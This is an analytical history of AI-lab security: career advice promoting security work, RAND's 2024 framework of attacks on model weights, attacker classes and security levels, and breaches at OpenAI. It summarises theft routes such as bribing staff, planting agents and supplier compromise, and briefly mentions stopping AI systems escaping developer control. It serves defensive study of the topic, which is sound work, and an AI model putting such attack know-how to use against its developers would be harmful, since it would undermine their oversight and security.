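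Open Philanthropy had failed to hire its security expert, but one of its co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, also came to support the idea. In February 2023, he included security in a post about jobs that could help with the risks of advanced AI. He later discussed with 80,000 Hours why security was so important and underrated, and 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) opens with his argument that the future of humanity could depend on it. His support made readers take the idea more seriously, but it was hardly independent confirmation, because the 2019 post came from people who had worked at the same organization as he had.

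80,000 Hours made information security a priority career path in April 2023. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* repeated the 2019 arguments about theft and racing, and added evidence of demand. Staff had spoken to many people at key organizations, particularly AI labs, who often said that security roles were very important but hard to fill. Many of these employers also wanted people who cared about preventing catastrophe.

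The announcement also cites an official forecast that the number of information security analysts in the United States would grow by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2031. That figure covers all employers, including banks and hospitals, so it shows that a trained person would find work but provides very little information about AI labs. The labs' own accounts are more relevant, but any employer that wants more applicants could be expected to give similar ones, and 80,000 Hours did not say how many posts were open or for how long.

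For training, the announcement mostly referred readers to Bloomfield's review. It also said that they needed some technical aptitude and should not enter the field if they would dislike the work. The staff felt comfortable promoting the path partly because the personal risk was low, since someone who never got a job at an important organization would still have skills that other employers wanted. Zabel and Muehlhauser had said much the same in 2019, but warned that directly relevant jobs might be hard to find.

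### Can a lab keep a determined state out?

If security cannot stop the most capable states, the advice sends people into work that will fail where it matters most. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post raised this objection. The commenter thought labs could probably defend themselves against most attackers, but that a top state had too many ways to get at least the source code, including bribing insiders and tampering with supplies. In the commenter's view, stopping such a state would require treaties or mutual threats. Another reader doubted that even the largest technology companies could stop a motivated great power.

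The reply to both was that nobody knew. An ordinary technology company would fail, but one that made an extraordinary effort might succeed, and this hypothesis was untested but worth testing. If AGI projects cannot be secured, many plans for making AI safe fail too, because they assume that a careful developer keeps control of its system. This is a good reason for some people to find out whether they can be secured, but a weaker reason for many people to spend years training before anyone knows.

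Schneier had already given Wiblin a different reply. He said that attack is easier than defence, and that an agency such as America's National Security Agency (NSA) can get into almost any computer it wants. But even a state has a limited budget and many targets. If breaking into an organization costs more than its secrets are worth to the attacker, or more than breaking into the next target, the attacker will often go elsewhere. Each improvement in security therefore does some good, even though none makes the organization safe.

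This works well for a human rights group, Wiblin's example, but is less comforting for a lab whose models are worth billions, since a state might put that lab near the top of its list of targets and spend almost any amount to get in. Wiblin raised this with Schneier, who pointed to Google. The Chinese government and the NSA had both penetrated the company, which then did a lot of work on its defences. Google now considered itself secure against most state attacks, and Schneier thought it probably was, though he did not know the details.

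Wiblin put the question to DasSarma more bluntly, asking whether labs should stop training any model that would be disastrous if it leaked, since they could not reliably protect their models. She agreed that the difficulty was a reason not to train such models, but expected people to build them anyway because their abilities were so appealing. She said better tools for detecting an attack in progress would at least contain a model for longer. Her answer justifies security work if labs keep training such models, but leaves open whether any particular lab should.

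Ladish was more definite by February 2024. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he called securing weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needed no new fundamental science, but he did not think companies could solve it without the government. One reason was that labs normally test their defences by hiring attackers, and even the best of these are less skilled than a top state's. Hired attackers also cannot legally plant a spy on the staff or threaten a supplier's engineers. On this view, people who followed the career advice into a lab could do much of the work, but the lab could not tell on its own whether they had done enough.

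In another comment on the 2022 post, a reader questioned whether spying was always harmful. A developer that learns its rivals are far behind may be less tempted to cut corners, and spying could help check whether countries are keeping an agreement. In Bostrom's simple model of a race, however, knowing about rivals' progress increases the danger on average. Both can be true, because learning that a rival is close or ahead can tempt a developer to cut more corners. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm.

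### Helping a company that may be dangerous

People who worry about AI disagree about whether anyone should work for a frontier lab. A security engineer keeps the company running and protects its investment, which may help it build dangerous systems sooner. Bloomfield argued that security is a comparatively safe choice, because preventing attacks usually makes the world safer even when the victim's work is of doubtful value. When criminals hack a company, much of the harm falls on outsiders, such as customers who trusted it with their data.

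The reply is convincing for customer data. For weights, it depends on who would otherwise get them. If a hostile state would otherwise also get a powerful model held by a somewhat careless lab, protecting the weights helps even if one has a low opinion of the lab. But good security also makes it easier to raise money and win customers with strict requirements, which speeds the lab up. Tighter security can also slow it down, as DasSarma pointed out, by making it harder for researchers to share work and experiment quickly. Nobody in this debate measured which effect was larger.

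In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver, who works for the same funder (now called Coefficient Giving), recommends security work but accepts that it could also have bad political side effects. A lab or country that nobody can steal from may gather too much power, and a rival that cannot catch up by theft may be more tempted to strike first. Chaver calls these concerns reasonable and does not try to refute them. They apply mostly to very strong security, which the labs of 2023 were far from having.

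### Too many security specialists, too few of everyone else

The advice risked drawing too many people away from other jobs that labs and safety organizations needed to fill. A security specialist who had advised effective altruists on IT careers for several years, mostly at conferences, saw signs of this. The specialist had often reassured people in computing that they did not need to retrain as machine learning researchers. Once the community began talking about information security, people started asking how to retrain for that instead.

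The mentor thought that having too many security specialists would be bad even for security, because safe systems depend on the people who build and run them. An organization with an IT team and one security specialist is likely to be more secure than one with a security team and no other technical staff. Organizations working on AI risk particularly needed people to build and maintain cloud systems. The mentor still called security a great choice, but didn't think every IT worker should switch to it.

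DasSarma's experience supports this. She said that infrastructure engineers were in great demand, that few people seemed to want the work, and that Anthropic could immediately hire four or five more people to do what she did. 80,000 Hours reassured readers that people with security skills can easily find work elsewhere. That helps someone who retrains and finds no suitable job, but it doesn't help the lab whose servers they might have run.

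A commenter on Bloomfield's review gave another reason to doubt that many people should retrain, arguing that an organization could hire ordinary security contractors and explain its unusual concerns to them. Someone with experience in the field answered with two cases. In one, a company with altruistic aims had hired contractors and told them plainly what it cared about. The contractors still wrote a security policy meant to reassure business customers, in which they told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale.

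In the other case, the security chief of a large technology company was asked how AI start-ups should deal with the danger of leaks, and suggested that they buy insurance. Insurance would compensate the start-up but not anyone else harmed by a leak. The chief accepted this once it was pointed out, and had never needed to think about harm beyond the company.

The 2019 exchange about consultants had lacked examples like these, though two anecdotes cannot show how common the problem is. The commenter sensibly concluded that if contractors have the skills and only misunderstand the aim, a small advisory firm could brief and supervise them for many organizations, and relatively few people would need to learn the whole profession.

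### Experience before motivation

80,000 Hours has since changed the audience for its advice. In April 2026 its website still listed Bloomfield's title, "Information security in high-impact areas". By the middle of that year the page had been renamed "AI security" and labelled "Recommended for those with security experience". 80,000 Hours now advises such people to apply for jobs straight away, because they can learn what they need about AI as they go, whereas an AI specialist would take much longer to become good at security.

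This nearly reverses the 2019 conclusion, which favoured people who already cared about catastrophe. The new page puts experience first, mainly because there is less time to train people. A newcomer who began training in 2019 could be a seasoned engineer by 2026, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI is now advancing too fast to wait that long again. It still values a focus on catastrophic risks, which it thinks few security professionals have.

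Beginners still get some advice, though much less than Bloomfield gave them. They are advised to master one narrow subject quickly, such as a method of verifying hardware, or to join a research fellowship or a leading academic group. Besides preventing theft, the field now includes stopping AI systems from escaping their developers' control and checking that countries keep to agreements about AI.

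Chaver's findings support this. She estimated that about 120 people had contributed significantly to the neglected parts of the field, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. The people in shortest supply included mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, large cloud companies or national security, and engineers who knew AI infrastructure in depth. The mentor's fear and the labs' complaints about hiring are therefore compatible, since a field can have plenty of beginners and still lack the experienced people it needs.

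### Whom the advice moved

One reader applied for a security rotation at Google because of the 2019 post, the clearest case of someone acting on it. Another sign of interest was a Facebook group for effective altruists considering security careers, which existed by December 2019, according to an update that Zabel and Muehlhauser added to the post. Neither shows whether anyone went on to protect an AI lab.

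Ladish saw a larger change between 2022 and early 2024. Many more people were approaching Ladish and 80,000 Hours about security, about a hundred came to a gathering at the hacker conference DEF CON, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, ran a reading group to train engineers. Anthropic's own security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people. Ladish had been trying to recruit people to the field and was well placed to notice new interest, but could not separate the effect of the advice from other changes in those two years, such as ChatGPT making AI famous and the labs having far more money for hiring.

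This evidence is all anecdotal. Neither Ladish's talk nor the April 2023 announcement says how many readers changed career, and Chaver's count of contributors does not record why they got involved. A useful survey would ask security staff at the labs when they first considered the work, what they had read by then, and what they would otherwise have done. Without the last question, the survey would overstate the advice's effect by including people who would have entered the field anyway.

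The two Anthropic employees who spoke most publicly about the work in 2022 are poor examples of the post's influence. *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024) introduces Ladish as someone who helped build the company's security team, but he had already worked in security at other companies and run a consultancy, and Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked him for help with the post. DasSarma had read about AI safety online at school and come across it again in California. She got the job after a friend at another AI research group heard that Anthropic needed help with its infrastructure and suggested she get in touch.

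## RAND's reports on securing model weights, 2023 and 2024

People who followed the career advice into a lab still had no agreed account of who might steal model weights, how, or what would stop them. Each lab wrote its own security plan and kept most of it private, so outsiders could not compare labs. In February 2024, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish listed RAND's effort to work out what securing weights would require as one of the signs of progress since 2022. RAND published the results that May.

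### How the researchers reached their estimates

Sella Nevo directs a RAND centre that works on biological threats and emerging technologies, much the same dangers that had worried Zabel and Muehlhauser. In 2023, he and four co-authors, including RAND's president, Jason Matheny, published an interim report listing about 40 ways to steal model weights. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo said he worried more about future models than current ones. He thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter a great deal to national security within two years.

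*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) then set out the full framework, which RAND announced in its 30 May newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. Five of the six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs and is now chief executive of Irregular, a security-testing company that could profit from the report's recommendation that labs hire skilled outside testers.

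The main evidence is interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and four more had previously worked at one. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The acknowledgements include Clinton, Heim and Karnofsky, who had already made the case for this work, as well as Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, and Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director. By 2024 senior government officials were contributing to an argument that in 2019 had come mostly from people who read each other's drafts.

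The researchers first collected attack methods from the interviews and published sources, then looked for real cases of each. They kept a method if they found a real case, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that never became public. They then asked the experts how feasible each method was for different attackers, showed them draft scores, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. The final scores summarise what well-placed people believed. They do not measure any company's defences, because the researchers neither inspected a lab nor tried to break into one.

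### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The final list has 38 methods in nine categories. Several cover what most people mean by hacking. An attacker may run unauthorized code by exploiting a software flaw, steal or guess a login, or defeat the system that checks logins and permissions. Sometimes an attacker can bypass that system by taking a second copy of the weights that someone has left on a less protected machine.

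One category is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software and ways of copying a model through its answers, such as distillation. Another covers eavesdropping and other indirect ways to get data out, even from computers with no network connection.

Physical access attacks range from leaving infected USB sticks for staff to find to a military takeover of the building. Attacks at the extreme end are rare but have happened. Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took its servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. Soldiers forced their way into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

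Attackers can also go through a supplier, as when thieves used the heating and ventilation system of the American retailer Target to reach the financial details of 110 million customers. The last category, human intelligence, includes bribing or threatening an employee and getting a spy hired.

Nevo and colleagues stress that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, a bribed engineer can still steal the weights from a lab with perfectly secure software.

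### Five classes of attacker

The table shows the people, time and money behind each of RAND's five classes of attacker. Each class can do everything the class below it can.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur | One person with limited skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
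| OC3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, for several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

The OC (operational capacity) classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several. According to Nevo and colleagues, a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a lab faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model. This fits Ladish and Heim's point that a state would decide whether to attack a lab based on what it believed about the lab's work.

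Insiders fit awkwardly in OC3, because a disgruntled researcher has no million-dollar budget but already has access to the building and its systems. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the security measures only partly overlap.

### Which class could carry out which attack

Every method has a score from 1 to 5 for every class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means over 80.

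The score is for one operation against one target, an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to carry it out, given the cost and risk. It is based on the member of each attacker class best suited to the operation, so the OC3 score for bribery may not apply to every criminal gang.

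The next table counts, from these scores, how many methods in each category give an attacker a better than 60 per cent chance.

| Category | Methods listed | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stealing or misusing logins | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defeating the access system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Going round the access system | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
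| Eavesdropping and isolated networks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

Amateurs have such a chance with none of the methods, OC2 attackers with two, and a crime syndicate with 13, so a company with basic security is vulnerable even if no state targets it. Going from OC4 to OC5 adds 11 more methods. Over half of those involve physical access or human intelligence, which better software would do little to stop.

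### Five levels of protection

Each security level (SL) has the same number as the attacker class it should stop. SL1 should stop most amateurs, and someone could plausibly claim that an SL5 system stops most OC5 operations. The researchers list a "benchmark" for each level, the minimum set of measures they think would achieve it. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also needs every measure from the first three levels.

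SL1 consists of protections that a careful small company can buy or switch on, including antivirus software, two-factor authentication, software updates within about two weeks, and a record of who has opened the weights. At SL2, the lab applies well-known good practice everywhere. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, manages its encryption keys properly, pays an outside company to test its defences, and has a qualified team on call day and night. SL2 includes no measures to stop insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

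At SL3, a lab starts to distrust its own staff and computers. It keeps the weights in a few central places and allows no more than 50 people to work with them directly, on isolated machines, and no more than 20 to make copies. Most researchers use software that lets them run or adjust the model without reading the weights themselves.

One option is to limit how much data can leave the server. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, an allowance that Nevo and colleagues suggest. A researcher acting alone would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to steal the whole model, and fifty working together would need 20 months. But a compressed or partial copy may be almost as useful, so Nevo and colleagues advise labs to assume that the part worth stealing is at most a tenth of the file. That would cut the times to about eight years for one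 researcher and two months for fifty.

At SL4, the lab builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. It puts the weights on physically separate machines whose cables can carry out at most about 5 per cent of the model's size in a year. It bans phones near these machines and uses confidential computing, hardware that protects data even while a chip is working on them. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state hackers, and can veto decisions that the product teams want.

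SL5 requires stricter security than any company normally uses. The lab keeps weights either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamper-proof devices that return the model's outputs but cannot release the weights. In 2024, nobody had built such devices for AI. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works with the system alone, and protection meets the American government's requirements for its most closely held secrets.

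The upper levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. This is because a state may have many zero-days in reserve, so some layers will fail without warning.

### Following one kind of attack through the tables

The scores for human intelligence attacks show how the attacker classes relate to the security levels. They estimate each attacker class's chance of success against a company with basic security.

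| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a trained agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining leverage over the organization, such as through investment | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Winning the cooperation of its leaders | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

By these estimates, criminals are as good at bribery and threats as an ordinary state operation. States are better at slower methods because they can train an agent before choosing which company to send them to. The estimated chance of getting an agent hired is at most one in five for criminals and more than four in five for an ordinary state operation.

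Nevo and colleagues point out that a recruiter can lie about who they are, so even loyal employees who would refuse a bribe might be persuaded to help. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast, for example, might help someone who claims to want to slow it down. A spy could exploit the same concern about AI risk that some labs look for when they hire.

The researchers placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack that the defence addresses. Bribery scores 4 at OC3, so SL3 has to include defences against it. At that level, the lab runs background checks on all employees, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains everyone to report suspicious behaviour. Reporting seems worthwhile, because a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking secrets found that in almost 40 per cent of cases somebody had noticed worrying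 behaviour before the arrest. SL3 also requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, so a bribed engineer cannot make them alone.

RAND scores getting an agent hired at 1 for OC3 attackers and 3 for OC4 attackers, so it introduces stricter vetting at SL4. At that level, people with direct access to the weights undergo checks modelled on those for American staff who handle nuclear weapons. The lab periodically tests employees' integrity and examines its investors to prevent any of them from pressuring the lab for access. Staff also know how to contact the FBI if they suspect a senior executive.

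The percentages in the tables apply before the lab adds the defences. Nevo and colleagues give no second set of scores for a lab at SL3 or SL4, so the tables don't show how well the defences work. For example, readers can't tell how far screening every six months lowers the chance of a successful bribe.

### Urgent steps, and steps that take years

In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent priorities that labs had not yet fully carried out, most of them from SL3. It recommended that labs make a security plan specifically against theft of the weights, gather all copies into a few monitored systems, and give fewer people access to them. It also recommended making the software around the weights harder to misuse, setting up programmes against insider threats, building several layers of defence, and hiring outside testers skilled enough to imitate real attackers. The last priority, confidential computing,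 was harder than the others but had strong support among the experts. RAND thought a lab that prioritized these steps could finish most of them within about a year.

RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from OC5 attacks, those by the most capable states, and that developing and installing the necessary measures might take around five years. It doubted that this would happen unless somebody pushed for it. The labs would probably need help from national security agencies, partly because a company cannot easily tell which chip suppliers a foreign service has penetrated and has no counterintelligence service of its own.

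Government officials paid the study at least some attention. At a RAND event in July 2024, Nevo shared a panel with an official from the NSA's AI Security Center and one from CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency. The following month, the 80,000 Hours podcast covered the study in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

### How much weight the numbers can bear

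The scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges, or comments without a number. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages.

The experts agreed fairly well about the first three attacker classes and much less about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spies, suppliers and physical attacks. The case for the expensive upper security levels depends mostly on the scores they disagreed about.

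The scores may be biased upward. Nevo and colleagues set aside an expert's opinion that a class of attacker could not do something if they knew of cases where such attackers had done it. They could rarely reject an opinion that an attack was possible in the same way, because hardly any evidence can rule an attack out. They worry more about the opposite error. National security experts told them that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks the experts knew of had never become public, so a list built partly from public cases would leave a lot out. Both biases are plausible, and the interviews cannot show which is larger.

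Another difficulty is that the researchers treat a score of 1 as infeasible when they assign defences to levels, although it covers chances of success of up to 20 per cent. If ten independent operations each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The researchers mention that repeated attempts raise the total risk, but they do not account for this in their rule for assigning defences.

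The report is inconsistent even about how many attacks only states could carry out. The summary gives about a dozen and the main text gives eight, while the scores list nine methods rated 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. The difference is unimportant, but it is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

The scores also date from 2024, and the attacker classes assume that human experts do the work. Nevo's later proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If an AI system can do much of what ten skilled hackers used to do, $10,000 may buy an attack that once cost far more. Labs can use the same tools to find their own flaws, so AI could end up helping either attackers or defenders more, and the 2024 scores can no longer show which side has the advantage.

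The rankings are more reliable than the percentages. The estimates would have to be wrong in strange ways for amateurs to be more dangerous than spy agencies, or for stolen logins to be a rare problem. The alternative in 2024 was for each lab's security team to rely on its own private guesses, which would have been no better tested and which outsiders could not have criticized.

### Following the list, or being secure

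Ranked levels can lead a company to mistake following a policy for being secure. A lab might tick off every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on an old server. It might also find a measure too disruptive, adopt a weaker one, and call the two equivalent. Even a lab that follows its policy perfectly can be breached, because nobody can write a policy that foresees every attack.

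Nevo and colleagues define each security level by the attackers it stops, and offer the benchmark only as a rough guide to reaching it. They say that the levels are not a standard or a compliance scheme, and warn that a rigid list can distract a company from its own weaknesses. From SL3 upwards, the benchmark includes tests in which skilled outsiders attack the system with access to its code and employees' passwords. They test each defensive layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system counts as having failed.

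This answer is good in theory, but it leaves "SL3" with two meanings. The term may mean that a lab has the listed measures, or that crime syndicates would fail to steal its model weights. The first claim is much easier to check, so people are likely to check it instead of the second.

Nevo and colleagues chose to define security levels, although general security frameworks had been moving away from them and towards letting each organization define its own needs. They accept that this newer approach is reasonable when a company's failures hurt mainly itself. If the public bears much of the loss, though, it matters that one company might consider protection adequate when another would consider it negligent.

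### Whether anyone can reach SL5

The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, SL5 cannot be achieved, and it is a mistake to plan on reaching it.

The sceptics have a strong case. An OC5 operation may have 1,000 specialists, years to work and methods that defenders have never seen. A lab also has to use its model, so it cannot simply lock the weights away. Even if adequate security is possible, it is unclear whether any company would tolerate the restrictions. Researchers would lose their usual tools and much of their freedom to share work, and most suppliers would fail the required checks. A lab racing its competitors would be tempted to accept weaker security.

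RAND holds that SL5 was impossible in 2024 but could become possible later. The definition requires only that someone could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations, which is less than sceptics sometimes assume. Such a loose requirement makes it hard to say what would prove the claim false. If Ladish is right about the limits of hired attackers, only a government could test SL5 realistically.

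Several groups have since tried to turn the idea into designs. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people now take part, including decision-makers from AI labs, chip suppliers and national security leaders. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want it to reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible and to be easy to update, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody would adopt such measures.

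RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more specific answer. Its design divides a data centre into separate parts, joins them with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between them. The design covers only finished models in use, which makes the problem easier. Training and research, where people need freer access to the weights, would need separate protection.

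These are serious replies to the claim that nobody knows how to begin, but weaker ones to the claim that a determined state would still get in, because designs have not been tested against attackers. The timetable has not shortened. Five years from RAND's 2024 report would be 2029, and Thiergart's target falls in 2028, but Gekker and colleagues estimated in 2026 that such protection would take at least another five years, or until 2031 at the earliest.

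### The same scale for algorithmic insights

Securing the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, again including Nevo, extended the scale to that knowledge, with 44 attack methods and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same attacker classes. The new levels apply in addition to the old ones, because a thief who gets the weights can learn some of the methods from them. A lab may still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks that spies want the weights more.

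Insights are harder to contain than weights mainly because they are so much smaller. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS, says that weights are uniquely defensible because of their size. Limits on data leaving a server that would make a lone thief take 83 years to steal the weights would not delay someone stealing a two-sentence idea.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe other properties that affect how easily an insight leaks, including how many people need it for their work and whether outsiders can guess it from a product's behavior. For example, rivals could learn that reasoning models were possible by using one, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. An insight often exists in several forms, so guarding the code alone is not enough.

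People are therefore a larger part of the problem for insights than for weights. In the 2024 scores, amateurs and lone professionals had at most a 20 per cent chance of stealing weights with any human intelligence method. But the experts rated human and organizational weaknesses as highly feasible routes to insights for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may also reveal an insight in a conference talk when no one is trying to steal it.

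The main remedy is compartmentalization, splitting up knowledge so that few people hold a complete idea. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly repeat ordinary good practice. At ISL3, the lab formally classifies its information, divides its network and starts a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 require isolated buildings with shielding against stray signals, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. Such rules would be harder on researchers than rules for protecting weights, because the knowledge being protected is spread through their everyday work. They could also slow the sharing of ideas that produces new insights.

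The evidence is thinner than in the first study. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person. They answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. This score measures how many experts thought an attack feasible, whereas the 2024 scores estimate how often it would work. An attack that all 20 thought feasible would get the top score even if none of them expected it to succeed more than half the time. The two sets of scores should not be compared, even though they look alike.

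### Stating the gap in common units

Before 2024, labs and their critics could dispute whether a lab took security very seriously, but they had little more to discuss. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that tied safeguards to a model's abilities. Such policies often specified which attackers a model should withstand, but Nevo and colleagues found that they included no concrete plans for the security measures required.

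The scale let people state the same disagreement more precisely. Suppose a company says that it can stop crime syndicates, and an outside reviewer finds that most of its engineers can copy the weights. SL3, the level meant to stop such groups, limits that access to 20 people, so the reviewer can name both the level the company has missed and the measure it lacks. If a government fears theft by ordinary state operations, it can ask for SL4 and use the benchmark to see roughly what companies would have to pay for. Labs later used the scale in their promises, RAND used it to set out options for regulation, and outsiders used it to rate particular labs.

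RAND deliberately did not specify which security level a model needs, because that depends on what the model can do, what its theft would mean for national security, and whether something similar is already free to download. Two people can therefore agree that a lab is at SL2 but disagree about whether it should be higher. The levels were also not rules that an inspector could enforce. When IAPS consulted 21 experts about the data centres where model weights are stored, it found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Its first recommendation was that Western countries write one.

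## Breaches and thefts that became public in 2023 and 2024

RAND's experts had to estimate how well attacks on a lab would work, because labs published almost nothing about attacks on themselves. Three incidents that became public in 2023 and 2024 gave outsiders some evidence. A hacker copied internal messages at OpenAI, an engineer took chip and data-centre designs from Google, and someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models online.

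### The intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times first reported the theft on 4 July 2024, in an article that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article relied on two anonymous sources, who said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

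OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so no threat to national security. OpenAI had never reported the breach publicly, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the public learned of it about fifteen months after the staff did. The Times did not say when the intrusion began or was discovered, so it is unclear how long the hacker went unnoticed.

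American breach-notification laws generally require a company to warn people whose personal data has leaked, but not to disclose the theft of research alone. Not disclosing the breach also spared OpenAI some embarrassment, but it meant that other labs could not learn from the attack and that outsiders have only the executives' belief about who the hacker was. If the executives were right, someone with few resources took design details from a leading lab, which fits RAND's later view that insights are much harder to protect than weights. Otherwise, a foreign intelligence service may have the material.

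Some employees feared that China could do the same, and the news also made staff question how seriously OpenAI took security. The fear about China was reasonable, since Microsoft's president testified to Congress in June 2024 about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack federal networks.

### Aschenbrenner's memo, dismissal and essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on the safety of future systems, wrote an internal memo about the company's security and sent it to members of the board. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called that security "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said that the human resources department gave him a formal warning after he sent the memo, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to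 board*. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. He says OpenAI told him that raising his concerns with the board was one reason. OpenAI told employees that he had leaked information. SecurityWeek quotes his account that the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after checking it for anything sensitive. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation".

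SecurityWeek thought the memo was the more likely reason. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company annoyed by an employee's memo may enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against that employee. Nobody has published the evidence that would settle the question, such as the dismissal letter or records of how OpenAI treated other staff who showed drafts to outsiders.

The order of events is also in dispute. On the podcast, Aschenbrenner said that a major security incident a few weeks after he first circulated the memo prompted him to take the memo to the board. The Times identified that incident as the 2023 intrusion. But in a longer version of the OpenAI statement, published in The Independent, Bourgeois said the company had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Either Aschenbrenner was referring to a different incident that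 has never become public, or one of these accounts gives the wrong dates.

In the same month as the interview, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which made the case for security to a much larger audience. He argued that researchers were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI, so leaks of algorithmic insights would do lasting damage within a year or two. Theft of model weights would matter most later, but defences against a capable state take years to build, so labs had to start on those immediately as well.

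His main historical example was the atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it could not and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians dispute how much this held the German project back, but the example shows that a single unpublished result can be worth a great deal to a rival.

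The argument depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. If AGI were a decade away, most of what leaked in 2024 would be out of date before it mattered. Schneier had made the same point about companies' trade secrets in general. The argument also assumes that rivals could not soon invent the same methods themselves. The Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese companies were building systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, which suggests that they either already had the secrets or did not need many of them.

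### Nineteen months at Google

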